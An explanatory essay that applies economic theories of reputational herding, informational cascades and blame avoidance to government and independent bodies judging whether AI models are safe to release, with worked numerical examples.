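# Reputational herding and blame avoidance among bodies that judge AI safety

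## AI safety verdicts and four reasons why judges agree

Reputational herding means following other judges' verdicts against one's own evidence to protect one's reputation. The standard account comes from finance, where *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy one another's investments and ignore what they themselves know because they worry about how the labour market rates them. A similar pressure may act on organisations that judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) models are safe. A "safety body" here means any such organisation outside the company that built the model, whether a government institute, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Its "verdict" is its stated judgement on a model, such as a risk rating, warning, clearance or ban.

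Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. Institute A has tested it and announced that it is safe to release. Institute B has almost finished its own tests, which suggest the model is unsafe. In several trials, it gave a novice usable help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Economists call evidence like this, which only B has, a private signal. If B warns about the model and it does no harm, B looks alarmist and A looks competent. If B clears the model and people get hurt, both institutes were wrong, but B can point out that A reached the same conclusion.

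Suppose B clears it too. Outsiders now see two institutes agreeing and may take this as twice the assurance, but whether they should depends on why B agreed.

### Who judges AI models, and who can stop a release

Most of the bodies that issue verdicts in late 2026 cannot block anything. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluates models, often before release, and publishes much of what it finds. An opinion piece from the Center for European Policy Analysis praises the institute's work but notes that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

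The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is on its third name. It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name is the title of its own NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it in late October as "recently renamed". "Super intelligence" here means AI and is President Trump's preferred label for it, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains.

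CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A framework proposed in 2026 would make its evaluation compulsory before release. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a set of comments on the proposal, CAISSI still could not block deployment, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. It may add another judge, because the government may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

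The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model and demand that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that don't comply. This is still not a licensing system, because developers don't need the Office's approval before launch.

Independent evaluators have no legal powers. CEPA names two, METR and Apollo Research. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in testing whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and scheming. Ten founding members launched an international network of government safety institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since established institutes.

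Real verdicts tend to be less blunt than Institute A's "safe to release". Many describe what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and leave the reader to work out what this means for its release. Two bodies sometimes report on the same model. For example, the American centre and the UK institute have both published findings on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A body that can only publish depends heavily on being believed, so it has good reason to care about its reputation.

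### Four explanations for one agreement

The most innocent explanation is **shared evidence**, where A and B agree because they saw the same data or used the same tests. In this version of the example, B's tests come out clean, as A's did, because both institutes ran the same set of questions. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a survey for the International Monetary Fund, calls this "spurious herding". Its example is many investors selling shares at once after interest rates rise, each reacting to the news rather than to the other investors. AI safety bodies could easily agree this way. The UK institute shares its methods on an open-source platform called Inspect, and it lists sharing findings with allies among its aims. A flaw in a shared test will mislead both institutes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two institutes with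 separate tests.

In an **informational cascade**, B follows A because A's verdict seems more informative than B's own evidence, so B really does change its mind. In their survey, Bikhchandani and Sharma explain this with a line of investors, and the same logic applies to institutes. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone tests it, that each institute's tests are right 70 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. A gets a good result and clears the model. B then gets a bad result, which exactly cancels A's good one and leaves B at fifty-fifty. In the survey, a judge in this position tosses a coin.

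Suppose B clears the model and a third institute, C, then tests it. C can infer that A had a good result and that B probably did too. Even if C's own result is bad, the chance that the model is safe is still about 57 per cent. (The general formula is (1 + *p*)/3, where *p* is the accuracy of the tests.) So C clears the model whatever its own tests show. The next institute therefore learns nothing from C's verdict, and it clears the model for the same reason C did. A long row of clearances may therefore rest on one or two test results. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that when tests are right only 55 per cent of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong answer 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a single judge working alone.

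In **reputational herding**, B reaches the same verdict as A but still thinks the model is dangerous. B clears it because being wrong alone would damage its reputation more than being wrong alongside A. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) describes managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them. Scharfstein and Stein's herding model explains precisely why a shared error does less damage.

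The idea predates the model and appears in Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes argued that a long-term investor who manages a fund overseen by a committee, a board or a bank is bound to look eccentric. If he succeeds, he only confirms the general belief that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, which is very likely, he gets little mercy. According to worldly wisdom, Keynes wrote, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Devenow and Welch name this remark as the motivation for Scharfstein and Stein's paper. Keynes's claim is stronger than the paper's, because his investor loses standing even when he is right.

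Keynes's investor also suffers because the board judges him before the long-term results are in. *How will they fare on "Judgment Day"?*, a student thesis by Oprea, models the effect of that delay. It contrasts a doctor whose unusual treatment is soon vindicated by medical tests with a central banker whose unusual policy nobody can judge for years. In the meantime, the banker's colleagues know only that he disagreed with them. Oprea argues that herding is more likely the later the truth emerges, which is worrying for a body assessing whether a model could one day help someone build a weapon.

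**Blame avoidance** means choosing whatever will attract the least criticism, whether or not other judges are involved. Suppose the minister who sets B's budget has been complaining about officials who hold up industry. B would then attract the least criticism by clearing the model, even if Institute A did not exist. After a scandal over a missed danger, B might attract less criticism by issuing a warning, even about a model with good results. If A answers to similar critics, the two institutes will often agree even if neither pays attention to the other. Keynes's remark fits this motive nearly as well as it fits herding.

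B may of course have several of these reasons at once.

### Telling the explanations apart

Agreement alone cannot show which explanation is right. For years, researchers on financial markets counted clusters of investors' trades as herding. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) argues that a common reaction to public announcements would produce clusters too. The same sequence of events may also fit more than one explanation. Devenow and Welch describe how banks in New England put off raising their reserves against bad loans for many quarters, despite mounting losses. When one bank finally raised its reserves, almost all the others followed immediately. Devenow and Welch present this as evidence for a reputational model, but a few paragraphs later they list banks' decisions to write down assets among the things that cascades may help to explain.

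Whether B herded depends on what it would have decided without knowing A's verdict. By Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition, an investor herds if learning of other people's decisions reverses her own. This definition covers cascades and reputational herding but not the other two explanations. Nobody can observe the verdict B would have given, but a change in the rules can come close to revealing it, and two such changes are particularly useful.

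One option is to hide A's verdict until B has committed to its own. B then can't learn from A's verdict or point to it to protect itself from blame, although it may try to guess what A will say. The two may still agree because they share evidence or fear the same critics.

The other test is to tell the public which body gave which verdict. Suppose A and B could already see each other's verdicts, and outsiders previously heard only a joint conclusion. Publication then gives neither institute new information about the model, so it should not change any agreement that comes from shared evidence or cascades. But it gives a judge who worries about reputation or blame more to gain or lose from the verdict.

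| Why B agrees with A | What B privately believes | If B cannot see A's verdict | If the public learns who gave which verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | The model is safe, because B's own tests came out clean | Agreement remains | No change |
| Informational cascade | The model is probably safe, because A's verdict outweighs B's tests | Agreement fades and B reports what it found | No change |
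| Reputational herding | The model is dangerous | Agreement fades and B reports what it found | The motive grows stronger |
| Blame avoidance | Possibly that the model is dangerous | Agreement remains, if both face the same critics | The motive grows stronger |

The two changes together separate all four explanations, though neither is enough alone. These are deductions from the definitions, and real cases will be messier. A stronger concern for reputation does not always produce more agreement, because some judges exaggerate their disagreement to look able or independent, which economists call anti-herding. The last column therefore shows a predicted change in behaviour but not its direction.

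The column on private beliefs offers a more direct test, when the data are available. If B's staff could answer in confidence, those in a cascade would say that the model is probably safe, and those who were herding would say that it is not. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that a main reason the causes of herding in financial markets are so hard to separate is the lack of data on what participants actually expect. A safety body would have this kind of data if it kept confidential staff assessments.

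### When following is the right decision

B should still take A's verdict into account, even when its own tests disagree. Suppose A had months with the model and access to secret intelligence, so its tests are right 80 per cent of the time, while B had a week and is right 60 per cent of the time. If A clears the model and B's tests find it unsafe, there is a 73 per cent chance that the model is safe, assuming the odds were even at the start and the two sets of errors are independent.

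A warning might still be right. With a 27 per cent chance of danger, it is the better choice whenever missing a real danger would be more than about 2.7 times as bad as raising a false alarm. An institute that believes the model is probably safe can therefore have good reason to dissent, and one that clears the model may be sensibly deferring to a better-informed colleague.

B's choice also affects the institutes that come after it. If B clears the model without publishing its bad result, C will read the clearance as a second piece of good news. Bikhchandani and Sharma show that a judge who cared as much about later judges as about herself would often go against the majority, even while believing it was right, to let the others know what she had seen. In their model, later judges would have almost perfect information if they could see the earlier judges' evidence as well as their decisions.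 B could therefore share its result without giving a verdict it believes is wrong, by deferring to A on the verdict and publishing the trials that went wrong.

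## The Scharfstein and Stein model with two AI safety bodies

The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's paper decide one after another whether to invest. They care only about how able they look to the people who will decide their future jobs, not about whether the investment makes money. Economists call this motive career concerns. In the AI safety version, Institutes A and B replace the managers. Investing becomes saying that the AI model is safe to release, and not investing becomes warning that it is dangerous. The labour market becomes an audience of ministers, legislators and employers who control the institutes' budgets and powers and their staff's careers.

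### The set-up

The AI model is either safe or dangerous. Nobody knows which, but everybody agrees on the probability that it is safe, α. Each institute is either able or poor at testing, and everybody agrees on the probability that it is able, θ. The institutes don't know their own type either. A new safety body might be in roughly this position, because it has few past verdicts to check against events. (Judges who do know how good they are behave differently, as the next section explains.)

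Each institute runs its tests and gets a good or a bad result. An able institute gets a good result with probability *p* if the AI model is safe and with a lower probability, *q*, if it is dangerous. A poor institute gets a good result with probability *z* in both cases, so its results don't help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

Events then run in this order:

1. A and B each see their own result.
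2. A announces its verdict.
3. B sees A's verdict, but not A's result, and announces its own verdict.
4. The truth comes out, and the audience revises its opinion of both institutes.

The audience revises its opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It considers every way the observed events could have come about and weights each by its probability. B's reputation is the share of the total weight that falls on cases where B is able.

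Scharfstein and Stein also assume that *z* = α*p* + (1 − α)*q*. The right-hand side is how often an able institute gets a good result, averaged over safe and dangerous AI models. Able and poor institutes therefore get good results equally often, so an institute can't learn anything about its own ability from its result alone.

Scharfstein and Stein's most important assumption is about how the two results are related. If A and B are both able, they get the same result, even when that result is misleading. If either is poor, the results are independent given the state of the AI model. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* that able judges observe "a piece of the same truth", while poor ones observe unrelated noise.

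Able institutes can still be wrong because some things are unpredictable. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous only when users connect it to a tool built after the tests. Two able institutes would both miss the danger for the same reason. A poor institute might raise the alarm by luck.

### Four possible reputations for B

Suppose half of all AI models are safe (α = 0.5). An able institute's tests are right 80 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2), a poor institute's tests are a coin toss (*z* = 0.5), and each institute is as likely to be able as poor (θ = 0.5). These numbers satisfy the equation, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

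Institute A goes first and has nobody to copy. If it gets a good result, it puts the chance that the AI model is safe at 65 per cent, halfway between the accuracy of an able institute and that of a coin toss. If the audience takes A's report as honest, A's reputation rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 when the report turns out to be right and falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 when it turns out to be wrong. A can therefore expect a reputation of 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.50 if it reports honestly, but only 0.65 × 0.286 + 0.35 × 0.615 = 0.40 if it lies. The same holds in reverse for a bad result, so A tells the truth.

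Suppose that A has announced "safe" and B must decide what to say. Suppose too that the audience infers a good result if B says "safe" and a bad one if B says "dangerous". The table shows the probability of each pair of results under each combination of abilities. All four combinations are equally likely beforehand, so the numbers in each row can be added without weighting.

| Outcome for B after A says "safe" | Both able | Only A able | Only B able | Neither able | Total | B's reputation |
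|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right together (both say "safe", and it is) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 1.20/1.85 = 0.65 |
| Right alone (B warns, and it is dangerous) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 |
| Wrong together (both say "safe", and it is dangerous) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30/0.65 = 0.46 |
| Wrong alone (B warns, and it is safe) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 |

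The top row gives the probability that both institutes get good results. If both are able, they get the same result, which is good with probability 0.8. If only one is able, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and if neither is, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B is able in the "both able" and "only B able" columns, which add up to 1.20 of the row's total of 1.85.

The other rows are calculated the same way, except that the "both able" column is zero whenever the institutes disagree. For example, when only B is able, B alone is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because A's useless test has to come out good and B's has to detect the danger.

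B started with a reputation of 0.50. A shared error lowers that by 0.04, while an error B makes alone lowers it by 0.37. This is what Scharfstein and Stein mean by **sharing the blame**. When both institutes wrongly clear a dangerous AI model, they may both be able and have been fooled by the same unpredictable problem. In the example, this explanation accounts for 0.20 of the total of 0.65, or about 31 per cent. It does not apply when only one institute makes the error.

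If B disagrees with the other institute and is right, its reputation rises only to 0.53, compared with 0.65 if both are right. This is because two able institutes never disagree, so the audience knows that at least one of them is poor. If able institutes are common enough, B can even lose standing by being right alone, like Keynes's unconventional investor. In this symmetrical version, the reputation of a lone dissenter who is right is 2*p*θ/(1 + θ), which is below θ whenever θ is greater than 2*p* − 1. If 70 per cent of institutes were able, B's reputation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.66 after it alone gave a correct warning.

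### Why B hides its bad result

Suppose B's result is bad. B can tell from A's verdict that A's result was good. The two results are equally reliable as far as B knows, so they cancel out, and the chance that the AI model is safe goes back to 50 per cent. B can now work out what to expect from each verdict:

- If B warns, its expected reputation is 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.33.
- If B says "safe", its expected reputation is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.56.

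So B says "safe". If these were the four possible reputations, B would expect a better reputation from warning than from saying "safe" only if it put the chance of danger above about 88 per cent.

The figure of 0.33 is the probability that B is able, given that its result conflicts with A's. Warning would reveal the conflict, and B's reputation would then match this probability. By agreeing with A, B hides the conflict and appears to have got the same result.

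If its tests give a good result, B has no reason to dissent. It would put the chance that the AI model is safe at 74 per cent and expect a reputation of 0.60 from agreeing, compared with 0.24 from warning. B therefore says "safe" whatever its tests show.

### A second verdict that carries no information

The audience can also work out that B will say "safe" after A has said "safe", so it stops treating B's verdict as evidence about either the AI model or B. B's reputation then stays at 0.50 even after the truth comes out. This is an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by acting differently. If B issued a warning instead, and the audience took it as a sign of a bad result, B could expect a reputation of 0.33 rather than 0.50. Being honest only some of the time would not work either, because each warning would still give B an expected reputation of only 0.33.

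B ends up with 0.50, not the 0.56 that tempted it to copy A. It would have done just as well on average by always being honest. Given that A has said "safe", B gets a good result 62.5 per cent of the time and a bad one 37.5 per cent of the time, so before seeing its result an honest B could expect 0.625 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 0.33 = 0.50. B would therefore lose nothing on average by binding itself in advance to report what it found, but once it had a bad result it would rather break the promise.

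The public loses the information in B's result. After A's verdict, the chance that the AI model is safe is 65 per cent. Seeing B's result would raise this to 74 per cent or lower it to 50 per cent, but B's verdict leaves it at 65 per cent for anyone who understands B's incentives. Someone who counted the two verdicts as separate evidence would put the chance at 74 per cent, although in 37.5 per cent of these cases B's undisclosed result should have lowered it to 50 per cent.

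B doesn't strictly have to agree with A. Moreno de Barreda points out that B could equally well contradict A every time. B loses nothing directly by giving either verdict and has no stake in what happens to the AI model, so an audience that expected automatic contradiction would learn as little from it as from automatic agreement. Scharfstein and Stein avoid this problem by assuming that the judges' words have whatever meaning best serves their employers. Agreement is the natural reading of the theory, but its firmest prediction is that B's verdict won't depend on B's evidence.

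### Do able institutes have to make the same mistakes?

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) wrote that their results on herding fail if able managers get independent signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000) that this claim is true only in a special case.

If the numbers stay the same but the results of two able institutes are also independent, A's result is no longer direct evidence about B's ability. The audience judges B only by whether it was right, so B's reputation will be 0.615 if it was right and 0.286 if it was wrong, as with A. After a bad result, B still thinks the AI model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Either verdict gives B an expected reputation of 0.45, so it has no reputational reason to misreport its result.

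This balance depends on α being exactly 0.5. Suppose α is 0.6, so that most AI models are safe, and nothing else changes. When A says "safe" and B's result is bad, the two results still cancel, so B puts the chance that the model is safe at the original 60 per cent. Saying "safe" now gives B an expected reputation of 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.4 × 0.286 = 0.48, while a warning gives it 0.6 × 0.286 + 0.4 × 0.615 = 0.42. B therefore copies A, even though able institutes no longer share their errors.

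When people already expect AI models to be safe, B suppresses a contrary result only after a clearance from A. If A had issued a warning and B's tests had come out well, B would again think the AI model was 60 per cent likely to be safe, and would gain by saying so. With α above 0.65, even A would ignore a bad result, because it would still think the AI model was more likely safe than not. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses "reputational herding" in this broader sense, for experts who slant their reports towards what their audience already believes.

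Moreno de Barreda ends the slides by asking whether what Ottaviani and Sørensen found is "really herding", which is a fair question. With α at 0.6, B believes the AI model is probably safe, so its verdict of "safe" is honest, even though the public never learns of B's bad result.

The difference is clearer with α at 0.4. After A clears the AI model and B gets a bad result, B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI model is dangerous. If results are independent, B warns, because it can expect 0.48 from warning and 0.42 from agreeing with A. If able institutes share their errors, B can expect 0.37 from warning and 0.54 from agreeing, so it clears an AI model that it believes is probably dangerous.

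Yet Ottaviani and Sørensen also have an example that passes this stricter test without shared errors. They add a third possible result, "inconclusive", which able and poor institutes get equally often. A decides by tossing a coin when its result is inconclusive. With α back at 0.5 and a fifth of results inconclusive, A's clearance is weaker evidence than before, because it might have come from a coin toss. If B's own result is bad, B now puts the chance of danger at 53 per cent.

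Suppose the audience expects B to say "safe" after a good or an inconclusive result and to warn only after a bad one. If B says "safe" and is wrong, its reputation will fall to 0.375, because the audience will allow for the chance that its result was inconclusive. A mistaken warning would lower it to 0.286. After a bad result, B's expected reputation is 0.47 if it says "safe" and 0.46 if it warns, so it says "safe" even though it thinks danger is more likely. With these numbers, B would also depart from any other informative pattern of reporting, so the audience again learns nothing from its verdict.

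Shared errors are necessary in two other situations. One is when A and B judge different AI models whose risks are unrelated. B then learns nothing about its own case from A's verdict, and can have a reason to follow it only if able institutes' results are linked in some other way. Ottaviani and Sørensen don't find this case very plausible.

The other is when an institute sometimes finds conclusive proof. Suppose that when an AI model is dangerous, an able institute has a 30 per cent chance of finding proof and a poor one has a 20 per cent chance. A has said "safe" on weaker evidence, and B then finds proof that A is wrong. If results are independent, B can expect a reputation of 0.60 from warning and 0.47 from agreeing with A, so it warns. If able institutes always get the same result, the figures are 0.44 and 0.51, and B keeps quiet about a danger it knows is real. The audience would eventually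 learn that B's warning was right, but the disagreement would still count against B. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that B is more likely to keep quiet when A has a strong reputation and when able institutes are only slightly better than poor ones.

Scharfstein and Stein published a two-page reply in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. The two sides' models have much in common. Ottaviani and Sørensen accept that shared errors increase the tendency to herd, and they see the theory's wider reach as a strength. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which presents a later model of herding by company decision makers, also finds that herding is more likely when experts' information is highly correlated.

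The model's result depends on which institutes share their errors. Scharfstein and Stein assume that the able ones do. But suppose poor institutes all run the same flawed public test, while able ones design their own. Agreement would then be a sign of poor work. Take the original numbers, with independent results for able institutes and identical results for poor ones. If B had a bad result, its expected reputation would be 0.62 from warning and 0.36 from agreeing with A. Even with a good result, B would do better to contradict A, by 0.52 to 0.44. B would therefore still have a reason to misreport its result, but in order to contradict A rather than agree with it.

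### Herding compared with informational cascades

Ottaviani and Sørensen fit informational cascades and reputational herding into one framework by separating two ways A's verdict can affect B. It can change how likely B thinks the AI model is to be safe, and it can change what B gains or loses from being right or wrong. Cascades work only through B's beliefs, and so does reputational herding when results are independent, which is why B's behaviour in the example with α at 0.6 looks so much like a cascade. When able institutes share their errors, A's verdict also changes B's rewards, because an error damages B's reputation less if A makes it too.

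*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) also treats Scharfstein and Stein's paper as a case where one person's action directly affects another's reward. It shows that with even a tiny reward for agreeing with earlier judges, the second judge always follows the first instead of tossing a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. Every later judge does the same, so all the verdicts depend on the first judge's test.

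In these examples, a cascade does no harm when there are only two institutes, because A's verdict reveals A's result and B combines that result with its own to reach the best available decision. The cascade starts to do harm with the third institute, whereas reputational herding can make even B's verdict a bad one.

Either can happen without the other. Suppose releasing a safe AI model is worth 1 unit to the public and releasing a dangerous one does 0.9 units of harm. If A clears a model and B then gets a bad result, leaving the odds of safety at fifty-fifty, release is still just worthwhile. A public-spirited B would therefore clear the model too, without revealing its bad result. If the two bodies' results were independent, a B that cared only about its reputation would be indifferent between clearing the model and objecting, and might report what it found. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that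 self-interest can improve the flow of information in such cases.

If the harm from a dangerous release rises to 1.1 units and the odds that the system is safe are even, a public-spirited B would warn, but a B that cared only about its reputation would say "safe" if able institutes tended to make the same errors. The larger the harm from a dangerous release relative to the benefit of a safe one, the more harm a second clearance of this kind will do.

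### What the theory leaves out

In this setup, neither institute cares what happens to the AI model or to the people who use it. Valsecchi (2008) explains in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of the theory of expert advice, that experts in models of this type want a reputation for good predictions and have no interest in the decisions that follow. This assumption makes the effect of reputation easy to isolate, but it is a harsh description of people who chose to work on AI safety.

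Moderate concern for the public could be enough to restore honest reporting. In the first example, with shared errors, suppose that B's verdict decides whether the release goes ahead and that a dangerous release does twice as much harm as a safe release does good. If B's result is bad, a warning would spare the public an expected loss equal to half the good done by a safe release. It would also lower B's expected reputation by 0.22, compared with saying "safe" to an audience that believed it. B would therefore report honestly if it valued the good done by one safe release at about 0.44 points of reputation or more. Concern for the public would not give B this reason to warn if its verdict had no effect on the release.

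The institutes also can't prove what they found. In the framework that Valsecchi describes, nobody can check an expert's message against the underlying evidence, so B can hold conclusive proof and still look like the weaker institute. A real safety body might be able to publish a transcript or let others repeat its test. The theory also assumes that the truth about the AI model always becomes known, whatever the verdicts were. In practice, if a warning stops a release, people may never learn whether the warning was right.

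In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the audience only revises its opinion. Valsecchi regards reputation in these models as only a stand-in for the role that experts' recommendations actually play in decisions. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, the audience also makes a selection based on what it hears, which can remove the incentive to herd. A ministry deciding which of two institutes to keep funding may resemble this audience more than Scharfstein and Stein's.

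## When career concerns produce conformity, silence or dissent

In the basic model, B hides its bad result because of four assumptions: B does not know how good it is, the truth about the AI model always becomes known, critics do not punish one kind of mistake more than another, and the audience can see which institute said what. If any of these is false, B may have reason to contradict A or to say nothing.

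### Judges who know how good they are

Suppose B has private grounds for confidence because its managers secretly planted dangerous flaws in some older AI models and its testers found nearly all of them. The audience doesn't know about this exercise. Ottaviani and Sørensen add a private hint of this kind to Scharfstein and Stein's model. An institute with a promising hint has a probability θ_P of being able, which is higher than the audience's initial estimate, θ.

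If B contradicts A, and the audience understands that B is promising, B can expect a reputation of θ_P(1 − θ)/(1 − θθ_P). Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, derived this expression. The top of the fraction is the chance that B is able and A is poor. The bottom leaves out the case where both are able, which the disagreement rules out. Copying A leaves B's reputation at θ, so a promising B ignores its own result whenever

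θ_P < θ/[1 − θ(1 − θ)].

With θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. If B privately puts its chance of being able at 60 per cent, it can expect a reputation of 0.43 from dissenting and 0.50 from copying A, so it copies. If it puts that chance at 80 per cent, its expected reputation from dissenting rises to 0.67, so it dissents.

B needs less confidence to dissent when able institutes make independent errors. The threshold becomes θ/[1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*))], which is 0.55 when able institutes are right 80 per cent of the time. A promising B whose chance of being able is between 0.55 and 0.67 therefore conforms only because able institutes share their errors.

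Once confident institutes dissent, however, weaker ones want to dissent too, because it makes them look confident. Brett Trueman studied the clearest case in 1994, in which forecasters know exactly how good they are. Suppose that A's clearance has put the chance that the AI model is safe at 65 per cent, that errors are independent, and that B knows whether it is able. An able B reports what it found. A poor B knows that its own tests are worthless and that the AI model is probably safe, so it ought to agree with A. But if poor institutes always agreed, only able ones would ever warn, so any warning would make B look able. With the earlier numbers, a poor B ends up warning about 39 per cent of the time, at which point warning and agreeing bring it the same expected reputation. About half of B's warnings then come from an institute that has learned nothing from its tests.

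This is anti-herding, which Avery and Chevalier describe as inefficient, but it still leaves the public better informed than copying does. In the example, a warning from B raises the estimated chance of danger from 35 to 52 per cent, and a clearance lowers it to 24 per cent. If B always copied A, the estimate would stay at 35 per cent.

The desire to look independent can also interfere with the sharing of evidence before anyone gives a verdict. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, decision makers who care about their careers contradict other people's recommendations too often, and some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. Advisers anticipate this and slant their reports, even if they care only about the right outcome. If B tended to contradict A, A would have a reason to slant what it told B.

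Rivalry can also encourage dissent, depending on how experts are rewarded. Valsecchi summarises two results by Ottaviani and Sørensen. If experts want a better reputation than their rivals, and their evidence is independent, they report just as they would if they cared only about their own reputation. But if the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, which is split in a tie, forecasters put too much weight on their private evidence. An unusual forecast is less likely to be right, but fewer people share the prize if it is.

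A safety body's age may also matter. In a model by Prendergast and Stole that Valsecchi also describes, experts know their own ability and make a series of decisions about the same question. At first they overreact to new evidence to look able, because able experts have more reason to change course. Later they underreact, because changing their minds would suggest they had been wrong. A new safety body might therefore exaggerate its early findings about a developer and then find it hard to abandon them.

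### Award-winning analysts

The magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks stock analysts each year, and some narrowly miss an award. Comparing them with the winners is one way to study how a better reputation affects behaviour. Liyue Yan's *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* makes a similar comparison between award-winning analysts and runners-up of similar ability. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the winners' behaviour after the award and subtracts the change in the runners-up's behaviour over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as a market crash.

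Analysts who won the award herded less afterwards. *Consequences of Winning*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, explains herding as a way to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even if that means being wrong more often. Winning should weaken this motive, because a lone error does less damage to an analyst with an award. In Yan's model, a high reputation also makes analysts trust their own evidence more. This makes the result harder to interpret, because even an analyst with no career worries would rely more on her own judgement after learning that clients rated her highly.

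Other studies of the same kind of award cast doubt on whether the extra independence is honest. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* reports that newly ranked analysts become bolder and more optimistic but less accurate. If they had been suppressing good evidence out of fear for their reputations, losing that fear should have made them more accurate. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares analysts who came third with those who just missed third place, and also finds that those who placed third become more optimistic.

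However, Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Bold forecasts came more often from analysts who were already accurate and experienced, so boldness may not have caused the accuracy. These studies are good evidence that a reputation makes people more willing to depart from the consensus, but much weaker evidence that what they then say is more truthful.

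### When nobody learns whether a warning was right

A regulator that can block releases has some control over whether people discover its mistakes. If it clears a dangerous AI model, people may get hurt and everyone will know. If it blocks a harmless one, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out that it was harmless.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, analyse this imbalance. Their expert recommends either a safe option, which always goes ahead and tells the audience nothing, or a risky one. If the risky option goes ahead, success raises the expert's reputation and failure lowers it. Here blocking the AI model is the safe option and releasing it is the risky one. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above

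loss/(loss + gain + bonus),

where the loss and gain are the changes in reputation after failure and success, and the bonus is any extra reward for success.

On the earlier figures, Institute A would gain 0.115 points of reputation by being right and lose 0.214 by being wrong, so it must be 65 per cent sure that the AI model is safe before it will clear it. A good test result makes it exactly 65 per cent sure, which leaves it indifferent between clearing the model and blocking it. Even a slight dislike of risk would make it block the model. If losing a point of reputation hurt twice as much as gaining one helped, the threshold would be 79 per cent and A would block even after a good result. A bonus of 0.115 for each harmless release would bring the threshold back to 65 per cent.

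In this model, adding another layer of approval would not change how cautious A is. It lowers the chance that A's clearance goes ahead, which reduces the expected gain and loss in the same proportion.

Lukyanov and Vlasova's main finding is that experts with high reputations can be the most cautious, because a failure would lower their reputation much more than a success would raise it. With the same test accuracy, an institute with a reputation of 0.90 would rise to about 0.94 after a harmless release and drop to 0.78 after a harmful one. It would need to be 77 per cent sure that a release would be harmless before clearing it. But their model assumes that a given test result is equally informative whatever the expert's reputation. An institute that is 90 per cent likely to be competent should also trust its tests more. In this example, a good result makes it exactly 77 per cent sure, so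 the greater caution and the greater trust cancel out. Lukyanov and Vlasova note that the pattern reverses if successes become more informative at high reputations, and that unknown experts with long careers ahead may take risks to build a record.

Their prediction seems to conflict with Yan's finding that award winners became less inclined to follow others. The difference may lie in whether experts can avoid being tested. Companies publish their earnings whatever an analyst forecasts, so an analyst who has made a forecast can't avoid having it checked. A good reputation could make judges more willing to disagree with others when their judgment will be tested anyway, but less willing to volunteer for a test.

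In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova show how an expert can permanently avoid having its judgment tested. An expert who gets a favourable assessment of a project can release or withhold a certificate that the project needs to proceed. The expert also earns a steady income that depends on its reputation. Nobody learns anything when the expert withholds, so it faces the same choice with the same reputation next time and withholds again. Even an able expert can therefore go forever without proving its ability. This happens only if the expert dislikes uncertainty about future income, as well as caring about its reputation. If only average income mattered, the expert would release every certificate that a client was willing to act on.

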